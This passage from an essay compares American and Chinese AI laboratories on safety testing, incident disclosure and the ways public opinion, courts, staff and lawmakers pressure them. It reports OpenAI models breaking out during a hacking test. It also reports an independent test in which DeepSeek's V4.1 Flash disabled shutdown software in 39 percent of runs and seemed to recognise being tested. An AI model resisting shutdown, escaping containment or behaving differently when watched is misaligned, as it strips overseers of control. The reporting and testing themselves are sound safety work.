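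Some of the difference may come from testing. OpenAI's models broke out during a test of their hacking ability, and a company that never runs such tests can't have that kind of accident. All three Chinese companies in the index failed on risk assessment. A company could therefore have a clean record because it is careful or because it hasn't run the tests.

Chinese companies also seem to disclose less. Tencent spoke only after outsiders had published their findings. In 2025 the security company Wiz found that anyone could open a DeepSeek database of more than a million records, including users' conversations with the chatbot. Somebody secured it within about half an hour of Wiz's warning, but DeepSeek never replied. American companies aren't reliably better at finding problems themselves. In *Rogue Chinese AI really wants to go to the zoo*, the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke finds it remarkable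 how much of this behaviour hobbyists uncover before the companies do.

These explanations should become easier to tell apart over time. If Chinese models remain about half a year behind, by early 2027 their agents should be able to do what OpenAI's did in July 2026. If a year or two then passes without a serious Chinese disclosure, weak agents will no longer be a good explanation.

### How public opinion reaches a laboratory

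Public attitudes can make a laboratory careful or careless only if they influence the people who run it. The table shows the main ways they can do so, with Western examples mostly from the Future of Life Institute's evidence.

| Route | United States and Europe | China |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | OpenAI rewrote part of a Pentagon agreement after a public backlash | Boycott threats against a sauce maker over AI and jobs |
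| Staff | Letters, resignations and some published whistleblowing policies | No published whistleblowing policy at the three companies graded |
| Courts | Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths | No lawsuit among the incidents listed for the three companies |
| Journalists | Reporters expose practices that companies hide | Some business reporting, but the state can suppress news of accidents |
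| Legislators and regulators | State and European laws on frontier AI | Regulators can act quickly, without waiting for public pressure |

Chinese consumers can get angry about AI. Colville describes in *Closing in on Mythos 5* how social media users threatened to boycott the chilli-sauce brand Lao Gan Ma over a claim that an AI inspection system had cut its quality-control staff from 600 to 48. The company denied the claim. This was consumer pressure, but it concerned jobs and was not aimed at an AI laboratory. Chinese laboratories also increasingly depend on foreign customers, so opinion abroad may affect them more than opinion at home.

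Employees in America have had mixed success in opposing military work. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against a military drone project, and Google let the contract expire. In April 2026 about 600 signed a letter against deeper work with the Pentagon, but within days there were reports that the Pentagon would use Google's models on classified networks. Employees at Chinese laboratories may object in private, but doing so is riskier because they lack protected channels.

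Chinese law allows users to sue AI companies and permits public-interest lawsuits, but in practice the strongest way to put pressure on a company is through the state. For example, a national cybersecurity body publicly named Zhipu's chatbot for collecting more personal data than users had authorised. Public anger can prompt officials to act, as it did after the Wenzhou train collision, but officials decide which complaints to take up. A Chinese citizen who worries about the information a model can provide on viruses has few ways to make a lab respond unless a regulator shares the concern.

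Americans have more ways to put pressure on AI companies, but they have mostly used them against harms that people can already see, such as suicides, sexual images and the use of AI in war. Nobody can sue over a pandemic that hasn't happened, for example. This focus on visible harms may be one reason why no company got better than a D+ for existential safety, even in countries with free newspapers and independent courts.

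Legislation is the main exception, because lawmakers can act before anyone has been hurt. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI, and the Illinois law requires independent audits. Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) reports that a Texas congressman called for compulsory safety testing and disclosure of incidents after the Hugging Face break-in. Companies push back against such laws. OpenAI, for example, opposed the California law, and reviewers noted its connection to a political fund. The American government can also act without new legislation. In June 2026, within days of the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order the company to suspend it.

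Independent testing may become another route in China. In October 2026 the Beijing group Fangcun AI published an assessment of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39 percent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2 percent when testers told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun added that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. That claim had been hard to trace, and it now has a named Chinese source. Fangcun took no money from DeepSeek and didn't need its permission, because it used only the public version of the model.
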